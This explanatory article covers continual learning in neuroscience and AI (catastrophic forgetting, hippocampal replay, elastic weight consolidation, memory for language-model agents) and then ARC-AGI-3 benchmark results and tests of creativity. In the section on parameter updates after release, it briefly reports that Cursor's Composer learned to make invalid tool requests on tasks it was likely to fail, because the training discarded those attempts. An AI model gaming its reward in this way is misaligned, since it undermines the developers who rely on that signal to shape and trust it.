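Suppose a network predicts food from two inputs, a lamp and a bell. Each input is 1 when on and 0 when off, and each has one weight. In task A, the lamp comes on alone and food follows, so the output should be 1. Training raises the lamp's weight from 0 to 1. The bell's weight stays at 0 because the bell is never on.

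In task B, the lamp and the bell come on together and no food follows. The network predicts 1 when the answer is 0. Backpropagation lowers both weights by the same amount until they add up to zero, with the lamp's at 0.5 and the bell's at −0.5. The network now gets task B right, but for the lamp alone it predicts only 0.5.

| Training | Lamp weight | Bell weight | Lamp alone (should be 1) | Lamp and bell (should be 0) |
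|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Task A, then task B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both tasks mixed | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Weights of 1 and −1 solve both tasks, and the network finds them if trials of the two tasks alternate. Training on task B alone doesn't produce these weights, because nothing in task B's data depends on what the lamp means by itself.

In larger networks the loss can be almost total, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a network to add one to other digits, and it soon got those sums wrong when they trained it to add two.

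People can lose early lessons too. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. Six of the eight bugs followed a simple rule and two broke it. One group saw many exceptions at first and none by the end. Only 19% of that group used both the rule and the exceptions in the final test, compared with 44% of people who saw the bugs in random order. Small networks trained on the same sequences showed a similar pattern, at 29% and 41%. The lesson was only 240 trials long, though, so presumably nobody slept between learning and the final test.

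### A fast memory and a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain limits forgetting by having two memory systems that learn at different speeds. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the fast one is the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that can store an episode after a single experience. Each episode uses a small and largely separate group of neurons, so a new memory does little damage to older ones.

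The cortex learns slowly, and each of its neurons takes part in many memories. This overlap helps it learn what many experiences have in common, but also makes it prone to catastrophic forgetting. According to the theory, the brain avoids this through replay. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent episodes, and the cortex learns a little from each one, mixed with older material. In the lamp example, the cortex would alternate between the two kinds of trial and could settle on weights of 1 and −1.

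The theory was partly an attempt to explain amnesia. In 1953 a surgeon removed large parts of both hippocampi from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. Afterward he could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept many from long before the operation, as one would expect if those older memories had already moved to the cortex.

Neuroscientists also have a possible explanation for how a synapse could store something immediately. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) describes behavioural time scale plasticity, which researchers first studied in the hippocampus. A synapse strengthens if its input arrives within a few seconds of a strong electrical signal in the receiving neuron. One or a few such coincidences can create a lasting memory.

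### Replay in sleeping rats

Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus, called place cells, fire when the animal is in a particular spot, so a run through a maze makes them fire in a certain order. *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep’s Function on Memory and Cognition* reports that Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that cells that had fired together in a maze tended to fire together again during later sleep. William Skaggs and McNaughton then found that they also fired in the same order. The sequence runs much faster during sleep than it did in the maze.

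To test whether replay helps memory or is just a by-product of the day's activity, experimenters interrupted it. Much replay happens during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes an experiment in which rats learned where to find food in an eight-arm maze. Whenever a ripple began while they slept, an electrical pulse disrupted it. These rats learned more slowly and did consistently worse than rats that received pulses between ripples. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* adds that lengthening ripples improves memory, which is hard to explain as a side effect of the pulses.

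The evidence from waking animals is less consistent. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida, 2024) reports that rats could still remember places when researchers disrupted their waking ripples. Ripples are also an imperfect sign of replay. *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay* (Giri, Kaya and colleagues, 2023) reports that rats kept awake after time in a new maze had ripples at least as often as during natural sleep, but less replay.

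People who smelled an odour while learning the positions of pictures remembered the positions better if they smelled it again during sleep. Electrodes inside human brains have also recorded speeded-up replay, and according to *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, stronger and more precise replay predicted better memory the next day.

Together, these findings are good evidence that replay during sleep helps memory. The theory's other claim, that replay moves knowledge into the cortex, has less support. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* reports that it is unclear where in the brain replay changes synapses, and by how much.

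### Experience replay and elastic weight consolidation

Engineers borrowed replay as early as 1992, when Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning. DeepMind made it famous in 2015 with DQN, which learned Atari games partly by training on random samples from its last million frames. In continual learning, a program can keep some examples from old tasks and mix them with the new training data. If the old data are gone, a second network can generate imitations of them.

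James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind took a different idea from biology in 2017. Some synapses seem to become harder to change after an animal has learned something, which may protect the memory. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, imitates this by adding a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on the new task, B. θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. The squared difference acts like a spring that pulls the parameter back towards its old value. The spring's stiffness, Fᵢ, is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameter would affect the probabilities the network gives to its answers on task A. The sum runs over all parameters, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one.

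In the lamp example, F is 1 for the lamp's weight and 0 for the bell's, because the bell was never on in task A. Only the lamp's weight has a spring pulling it back to its value from task A. Training on task B therefore ends with a weight of 1 for the lamp and −1 for the bell, and the network forgets nothing, even without any more training on task A.

The formula applies Bayes' rule approximately. What the network learned from task A becomes its prior for task B, and F represents the certainty about each parameter. But the method treats the parameters as independent, which can stop it from finding a solution to both tasks. Suppose that in task A the lamp and bell come on together and bring two portions of food, so both weights end at 1. In task B the lamp comes on alone and brings no food. A lamp weight of 0 and a bell weight of 2 would solve both tasks, but the method pulls each weight back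 toward 1 separately. With λ at 1, the lamp's weight stops at 0.5 and the bell's stays at 1, so the network's predictions are off by half a portion on both tasks.

In DeepMind's tests, one network using the method learned ten Atari games and kept far more of its skill than with ordinary training, but was less skilled than ten separate networks would have been. Such methods protect old knowledge, but Durstewitz and colleagues point to a more basic limitation, that the network still needs a great many small steps to learn anything new.

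Networks that train on a long series of tasks also gradually lose the ability to learn, as many of their units stop contributing. Continual backpropagation, a method that Richard Sutton helped develop, keeps a network adaptable by resetting a few little-used units at a time. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the same ideas, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from autumn 2026. However, the method's best-known results concern learning new tasks, not remembering old ones.

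### What language models can do in late 2026

Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni wrote in Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) that deployed language models "remain largely static". Most of what a model learns after deployment comes from the text it reads.

One way is to keep notes outside the model. Anthropic lets Claude agents save what they learn as files, which developers can inspect, edit and export. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a feature called dreaming, which reviews past sessions on a schedule, looks for recurring mistakes and useful habits, and reorganises the notes. The legal software company Harvey told Anthropic that, in its own tests, its agents completed about six times as many tasks once they could remember things like workarounds for particular file types. That figure depends heavily on how often the agents failed before. The name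 recalls sleep, but dreaming changes only the notes, not the model's parameters.

Another way is to put the whole history into the model's input. At 30,000 tokens a day, an input of a million tokens holds about a month of history, and one of 15 million would hold 500 days, long enough for most people to learn a job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that in-context learning might be enough for continual learning. But long inputs take a lot of computation. In a standard transformer, an input fifteen times as long needs 225 times as many comparisons between tokens. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) proposed networks with a core memory that changes while the model is running, which lets them handle very long inputs faster.

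Some companies do change the parameters after release. Cursor, which makes programming tools, collects billions of tokens from people using its model Composer, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the parameters. It checks that the new version hasn't got worse before releasing it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can repeat this process as often as every five hours. In a trial with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But the method needs constant supervision. At one point Composer learned to make invalid requests to its tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those attempts instead of penalising them.

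Composer's progress is a kind of continual learning, but it isn't sample-efficient. The rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch of sessions. One user's correction makes almost no difference, whereas a new colleague would need to hear it only once.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions required the model to use the facts, for example to work out whether a zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

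When the researchers trained each fact by repeating one statement, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly. A further experiment found that retention depended on how the model learned the later facts. Regardless of how it had learned an earlier fact, the model could answer 44% to 48% of questions about it after learning ten more facts from varied examples, but only 8% to 9% after learning ten through repetition. Narrow training causes much of the forgetting, as it did with the lamp and the bell.

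Some trace of the lost facts remained. Even when the repetitively trained model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given to a plain statement of that fact.

Forgetting is also a problem when developers train a model further on a large body of text. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a research system that updates a model by replaying experience from its use, cites evidence that larger language models forget more. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the loss to a small part of the network, the numbers it uses to score each possible next token. The damage was concentrated in tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. Changing one line of the training program removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven of eight settings where training was stable, in models of up to 12 billion parameters.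 Adding replay raised this to 80% in a test with Korean text. Replay still helps, but a good part of the forgetting had a cause that theories of the hippocampus would not have suggested.

Google researchers have come closest to copying the brain's arrangement. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) treats a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a sleep phase, in which the model first transfers what it has learned in context into parameters that change less often, then trains on material it has generated itself. The method consistently improved results on tests of long-text understanding, acquiring new knowledge, reasoning from few examples and continual learning.

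### Animals that change their minds abruptly

Durstewitz and colleagues are interested in how fast animals learn as well as how much they retain. In one experiment, rats learned to follow a visual cue to the correct lever. Then the experimenters changed the rule without warning, so that only the lever's position mattered. Each rat kept making mistakes for a while, then jumped suddenly from chance to nearly perfect performance. The activity of groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex changed abruptly at about the same time. The smooth learning curves in many studies come from averaging the results of animals that jump at different moments.

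Animals also keep trying alternatives when a rule seems settled, which is sensible if rules sometimes change. When a habit stops being rewarded, they suppress it without erasing it, so it returns quickly if the reward comes back. The traces of lost facts in Qwen3 may be similar to these suppressed habits, though nobody designed the model to keep them.

Durstewitz and colleagues think AI could borrow two kinds of mechanism. The first uses a network's activity without changing its synapses. Some networks have a continuous range of stable activity patterns, and an input can push them into one that lasts until something disturbs it. The brain seems to remember where the eyes are pointing in this way. An AI system could use such patterns to keep track of recent events, perhaps with far less computation than rereading a long input. For the second, they suggest that brains operate close to tipping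 points, where a small change in a few synapses can reorganise the whole pattern of activity, which could explain the sudden jumps.

The other kind is a mixture of fast and slow changes to synapses. Machines could combine one-shot learning with gradual learning, as the hippocampus and cortex appear to do. They could also follow the brain's timetable, in which the basic senses mature and stabilise before more complex skills. A robot learning a new job would then have to change only the higher levels of its network. Durstewitz and colleagues propose training AI models directly on recordings from animals solving such tasks, so that the models learn the brain's methods from the data. They also want AI researchers to test continual learning with changing rules and rewards, because the usual tests only add new categories of pictures.

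The rats' sudden jumps in performance are weaker evidence for an unknown learning mechanism than they may seem. Laboratory animals go through several stages of training before such an experiment, so they already know about levers, cues and rewards. Durstewitz and colleagues mention that gradual training can also produce sudden jumps in artificial networks. A language model can switch to a new rule after a few examples in its input, though Durstewitz and colleagues expect this ability to fail if the rule is too different from anything in its training. Fast plasticity has worked in simulations of small memory networks but is still largely unexplored in modern AI.

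### A proposal for machines that teach themselves

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue more broadly, in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, that engineers do most of the learning for today's AI systems by choosing the data, designing the rewards, deciding the order of training and checking the results. They say the model learns "essentially nothing" after release. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, can try it out, watch another child, listen to an adult or imagine what else the toy could do, and can switch between these without help.

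Their proposed architecture has three parts. System A learns by observing, as a language model does in pretraining, and System B learns by acting, as in reinforcement learning. System A gives System B a world model and a way to detect what is new, and System B collects better data for System A.

System M directs A and B but doesn't process pictures or control movements itself. It monitors a few simple signals, such as prediction errors, uncertainty, pain or the sight of a face, and opens or closes connections between A, B and a memory of past episodes. At night, for example, it could disconnect the senses and muscles and send stored episodes to A and B for practice. Dupoux and colleagues want System M's rules to be fixed from birth, like an instinct. This fits the view that evolution supplied compact rules for teaching a brain.

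They propose finding those rules with two loops of learning. In the inner loop, an artificial agent lives a simulated life and learns under a fixed System M. In the outer loop, an artificial evolution adjusts the agent's "genome", which specifies System M and the starting state of A and B, based on how well the agent did over its whole life. Each life gives the outer loop a single data point. They estimate that the search would take millions of lives with millions of data points in each, or at least a trillion data points in all.

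Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint, and no complete working version exists. Some parts have worked separately. Dreamer combines observation and action inside games, and other programs choose which memories to replay by how surprising they were. But nobody has shown that a fixed System M could coordinate such parts in a changing world, that artificial evolution could find such a System M, or that the result would learn faster than a system built by engineers. Dupoux's team thinks fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. They also warn that a machine with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended goals.

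The diagnosis has held up so far, though it is too early to judge the timetable. Cursor's model does learn after release, but only because engineers built the rewards and fixed them when they went wrong.

### Are notes enough?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and expected it to last for years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Amodei was more optimistic.

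The best evidence for notes comes from O'Neill and colleagues. When they put the relevant fact in the model's input instead of training it into the parameters, 91% of the answers were correct. The grading was more lenient than for the 46%, but the difference is still large. *DYNA* (2026) argues for storing new knowledge in an external database because a fixed model can't suffer catastrophic forgetting. A wrong entry is also easy to correct or delete. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that AI companies already train models to summarise their work when the input fills up, which is much the same skill as keeping good notes. Notes can also affect how well models do on unfamiliar puzzles.

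However, the 91% is the result when someone has already found the right note. An agent with a year of notes has to recognise which ones matter and reread them for every task. Notes also suit facts better than skills. Patel imagines a series of saxophone students who each get one attempt and then leave written advice for the next. None of them would learn to play, however good the advice became.

Another objection is that people remember details that seemed unimportant at the time but matter later, while a note-taker writes down only what looks useful. This is less of a problem for machines because they can save a complete record and search it, while brains have to store memories in a limited number of synapses.

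Even a complete record can help a model only through in-context learning. Durstewitz and colleagues think that in-context learning mostly recombines abilities from pretraining. If they are right, no amount of text will give a model an ability that it can't build from those. Cursor finds small gains worth retraining for several times a day, which also suggests that in-context learning has limits. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, another LessWrong essay, argues that models that learn by updating their parameters may be closer than most people assume, which would cause problems for safety research that assumes fixed parameters.

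External memory can therefore replace much of what the hippocampus does, and it may be all a machine needs for facts and written procedures. It doesn't replace the slow learning of the cortex. At present AI companies do that part themselves by training a new model on old and new data together, but they do so months apart, whereas the brain can do it during each night's sleep.

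## Unfamiliar puzzles without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games that don't explain their rules or goals. A player has to work out both within minutes, so the games test how quickly someone adapts to a new task, not how much they retain over months. When the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%, but by November one model had a perfect score.

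### The first two versions

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than its skill at any particular task. This is close to the idea of sample efficiency. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

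The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, even as they grew. They improved sharply from late 2024, when companies began training them to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, which take people about five minutes each. The best competition entry that year solved 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner solved 91.25%.

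Some of this progress may have come from training on very similar puzzles. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that a company can have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles, then train it on the correct solutions. As evidence, it cites an answer in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours, although its input didn't say which colour each number stood for. The foundation therefore made only 25 of the new games public. It uses another 55 to test companies' models over the internet and keeps the last 55 for a competition in which programs run offline.

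### How the games work

Every game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player knows which controls are available but not what they do. In one public game, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen. AI models get only the instructions "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and an explanation of how to reply.

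The games rely on a few basic notions that people have from an early age: objects persist, move and collide; shapes can rotate or enclose one another; things fall and bounce; and some things pursue goals. The games contain no numbers, letters or recognisable pictures, such as the keys and ladders that helped players in Dubey's experiment.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers also checked the levels against random play, which should solve any level after the first less than once in 10,000 attempts.

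### What counts as human performance

ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid at least $115, plus $5 for each game solved. Each person could try a game only once. Half of all attempts took less than seven and a half minutes. A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it completed every level.

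This is the basis for ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games, but most individuals can solve far fewer. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

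Scores also depend on how many actions a player takes. For each level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline, h, by the player's number of actions, a, and squares the result:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Without the squaring, the scores would be 50% and 10%, which ARC Prize considered too high for programs that try everything. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, so in practice the model that needed 100 actions would score zero.

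Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first four levels, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and fails the sixth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or 54%. A model that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game.

The baseline was originally the number of actions the second-best player took on each level. ARC Prize found that this rewarded luck. In at least one game, players had to choose between options before they could know which was shorter, and one unlucky early guess could spoil the score of someone who played perfectly afterwards. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median among players who completed the level. Scores rose by only about half a percentage point, but 100% now meant playing as efficiently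 as a typical successful player rather than the second-best one. The median still leaves out players who didn't complete the level, so on a hard level it describes only the stronger players.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of human play that the average tester scored 48% by this measure on the public games.

### From below 1% to 100%

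When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. These general models also did poorly at Atari games in AtariBench.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by the next two models, which did no better. They usually noticed what an action did but failed to work out how the game as a whole worked. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had seen one key rotate the bucket and another dip it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout and, like the people who sent the robot straight to the princess, was misled by a strong prior that didn't fit.

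Winning a level could even hurt later play. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions under the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. It treated the win as confirmation, kept a version of the theory on the second level, and never recovered.

Models improved very quickly over the summer. Their scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model in a test that controls what information the model receives and keeps, and which tools it can use.

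| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal. Weaker models are still far behind. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 in November but scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Finding a rule from ready-made examples is evidently not enough when the player also has to decide what to try.

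### What Astra wrote down

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to play as efficiently as people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

ARC Prize noticed that Astra described each game in a compact notation it made up during play. In a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes in order, with numbers standing for colours. Another note listed where on the grid to click for each operation. In a different game, it recorded the turn, the character's position and direction, and whether the character was carrying anything.

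These notes amount to a small world model made of objects, rules and plans, much like EMPA's, except that Astra devised its own suitable notation for each game instead of getting one from its programmers.

In a separate test, Astra could also run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. When it met new dangers, it added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and it used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

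Other researchers had already got similar results from weaker models by making them work this way. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a harness that has a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything the model has seen so far, and use the program to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the harness scored 99% on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several similar systems, including Tycho at 100%. So the models of early summer had much of the necessary ability but rarely used it without such a harness.

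The public games are easier, though, and anyone who builds a harness can study them first. ARC Prize had found in the spring that a harness could work well in one game and fail in another. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness on three of the games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a fourth game but left it at 0% in a fifth.

### Why the harness matters so much

When GPT-5.6 Sol took the test in July, the standard harness deleted its private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but had to work out everything else again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about forty pictures at most.

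OpenAI repeated the test on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning. The other, called compaction, summarises the history when it grows too long instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text.

In ARC Prize's tests, Astra scored 96.7% with the two settings on and its private reasoning turned off, compared with 62.7% with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Oddly, in the standard harness it scored higher with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its reasoning into its replies, which the harness keeps.

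Chollet accepted most of OpenAI's argument. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, he rules out harnesses built for this benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, as long as the company reports them and the cost. He acknowledged that this could make it harder to compare companies fairly. After Astra's launch, a comparison of its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised it for mixing the two harnesses. In the standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

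The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. The lower score shows that Astra often fails to write down what it will need later. This matters little in a game of a few hundred moves, where a harness can preserve nearly everything, but it would be a serious handicap in a job that lasts for months, where a model has to rely much more on its notes.

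### Small models in the competition

The yearly competition is a useful check because programs run offline on games that outsiders have never seen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won on December 4 with 72.56%, and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. According to ARC Prize, the team's earlier entry, which won a prize at the end of June, used a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. The team found that hand-made tools made it play worse.

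*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, based on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents test each idea with a short series of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files. During a game, they learn only through these files and the model's input, without changing any parameters. The whole run took nine hours on one graphics card.

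The entrants built these systems for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores aren't comparable with those of general models. But a model that anyone can download can evidently adapt to most of these games while running on a single card. So quick adaptation doesn't seem to depend on any secret methods OpenAI may have used for Astra.

### What the result shows about learning from few examples

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even when an AI model could finish a game, it would still need far more exploration, and so more actions, than a person. This is still true of programs that search by brute force. But once the leading models have understood a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

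In these games, Astra needed less experience than most of the people who succeeded, and more than half of people's attempts failed. This refutes the simplest claim about human sample efficiency, that people can learn new rules from a little experience and machines can't. In-context learning was enough for Astra to learn the rules, and no one has reported that it has a counterpart to the hippocampus or an innate reward for curiosity.

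The result is much weaker evidence of how efficiently models learn in the first place, because the action count starts only after the training that gave Astra its prior. A child who could solve the same games would have acquired a similar prior from far less data.

Part of Astra's prior may also be specific to such puzzles. The technical paper argued in April that a model's ability to reason, unlike a person's, is tied to its knowledge of the domain. If Astra had no special practice, its success is strong evidence against that claim. But the public games had been available since March, and a company could have generated thousands of imitations for training. A person who had spent years on similar puzzles would also need fewer moves. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which reduces the advantage of such practice but doesn't eliminate it.

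Counting only actions also favours a player who thinks for a long time between moves. The testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned money for each one they solved, so they had a reason to save time but not actions. Pressing a key is often the quickest way to learn what it does. A model can write pages of reasoning before it presses a key without lowering its score. Byrnes's objection to ignoring imagined practice applies here too, although nobody has measured how much of Astra's advantage comes from longer thinking.

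### What a game costs

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game. ARC Prize paid testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. If people solve 42% of games, they cost about $35 per solved game, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game. The real gap is probably smaller, because Astra played the harder private games and people would solve fewer of those.

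AI can also play for much less. One system on the community leaderboard scored 99% on the 25 public games in July for $400. That is $16 per game, less than half of what ARC Prize had to pay people for each game they solved.

The brain still uses far less energy. At 20 watts, it uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session, which ARC Prize values at 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra's $342 per game also covers hardware, staff and profit, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But even if electricity accounted for only 1% of the price, Astra would have used about 5,000 times as much energy as a brain. Frieder's system comes much closer. Its graphics card draws up to 600 watts, 30 times as much as a brain, for nine hours, long enough for a tester to play about 54 games. None of these figures includes the energy used to train the models.

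### Beyond closed games

The games are also much simpler than most things people learn. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, each game has a fixed goal, and a player can undo a bad move or restart the level. Someone learning a trade gets late and unreliable feedback, can't take back an expensive mistake, and may have to decide what counts as success. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra's score to be proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

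The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. In every ARC-AGI-3 game, a designer has invented the rules and the player only has to find them. According to Faisal, the next version will set tasks that require new ideas.

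## Tests of creative thinking and writing

Psychologists have tried for decades to measure how well people come up with new ideas. They usually call an idea creative if it is novel and useful or, for a poem or joke, novel and appropriate. This definition excludes nonsense as well as sound ideas that everyone has already had.

The philosopher Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a good metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style, as when a composer writes another fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas the old rules excluded. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues give Copernicus's astronomy and Einstein's relativity as examples of the third kind in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*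 (2026). They point out that researchers have hardly tested AI for it. The usual tests cover the first two kinds. Proofs of open problems may come closer to the third.

### Ten unrelated words

In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), test takers try to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Schapiro and colleagues give this sample answer: ocean, mathematics, hammer, justice, molecule, symphony, volcano, laughter, friction, taxonomy.

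A program scores the answer by looking up each word in a table called GloVe, which represents every word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts on the web have similar lists. The distance between two words is

100 × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between their lists. The score is usually the average distance over all 21 pairs among the first seven valid words. Suppose someone gave only three words: "cat", "dog" and "thimble". If the cosine is 0.8 for cat and dog and 0.1 for the other two pairs, the distances are 20, 90 and 90, and the score is about 67. Replacing "dog" with something as remote from "cat" as a thimble would raise it to 90.

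The DAT takes a few minutes and needs no human judges, but it measures only novelty, because the ten words don't have to serve any purpose. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared several families of language models with a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary. They measured distance with a newer method than GloVe and found that no family beat the random program. They then required every word to also relate to a cue, such as "unity". On this version smaller models often did best, while the more advanced ones gave more relevant but less novel words.

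The DAT is only a modest guide to human creativity as well. Scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with an older test, the Alternative Uses Task, in which people think of unusual uses for a brick or a shoe. Scores on that test correlate at only about 0.2 with the creative achievements people report, so they account for about 4% of the variation in those achievements. The DAT has some value for language models, since Schapiro and colleagues found that it predicted the quality of the models' creative writing better than three similar tests, even after adjusting for general ability.

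### Average people and top scorers

The largest comparison so far is Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues' *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026). They gave the DAT to 100,000 people and to models released between January 2023 and June 2025, collecting 500 answers from each model. Several models, including GPT-4 from 2023, beat the average person. None matched the average of the top half of people, and the top tenth scored higher still.

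GPT-4 averaged 85.6 at its highest temperature, a setting that makes a model choose improbable words more often. That was higher than 72% of the human scores. On a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so a model can score higher than most people and still be below that average.

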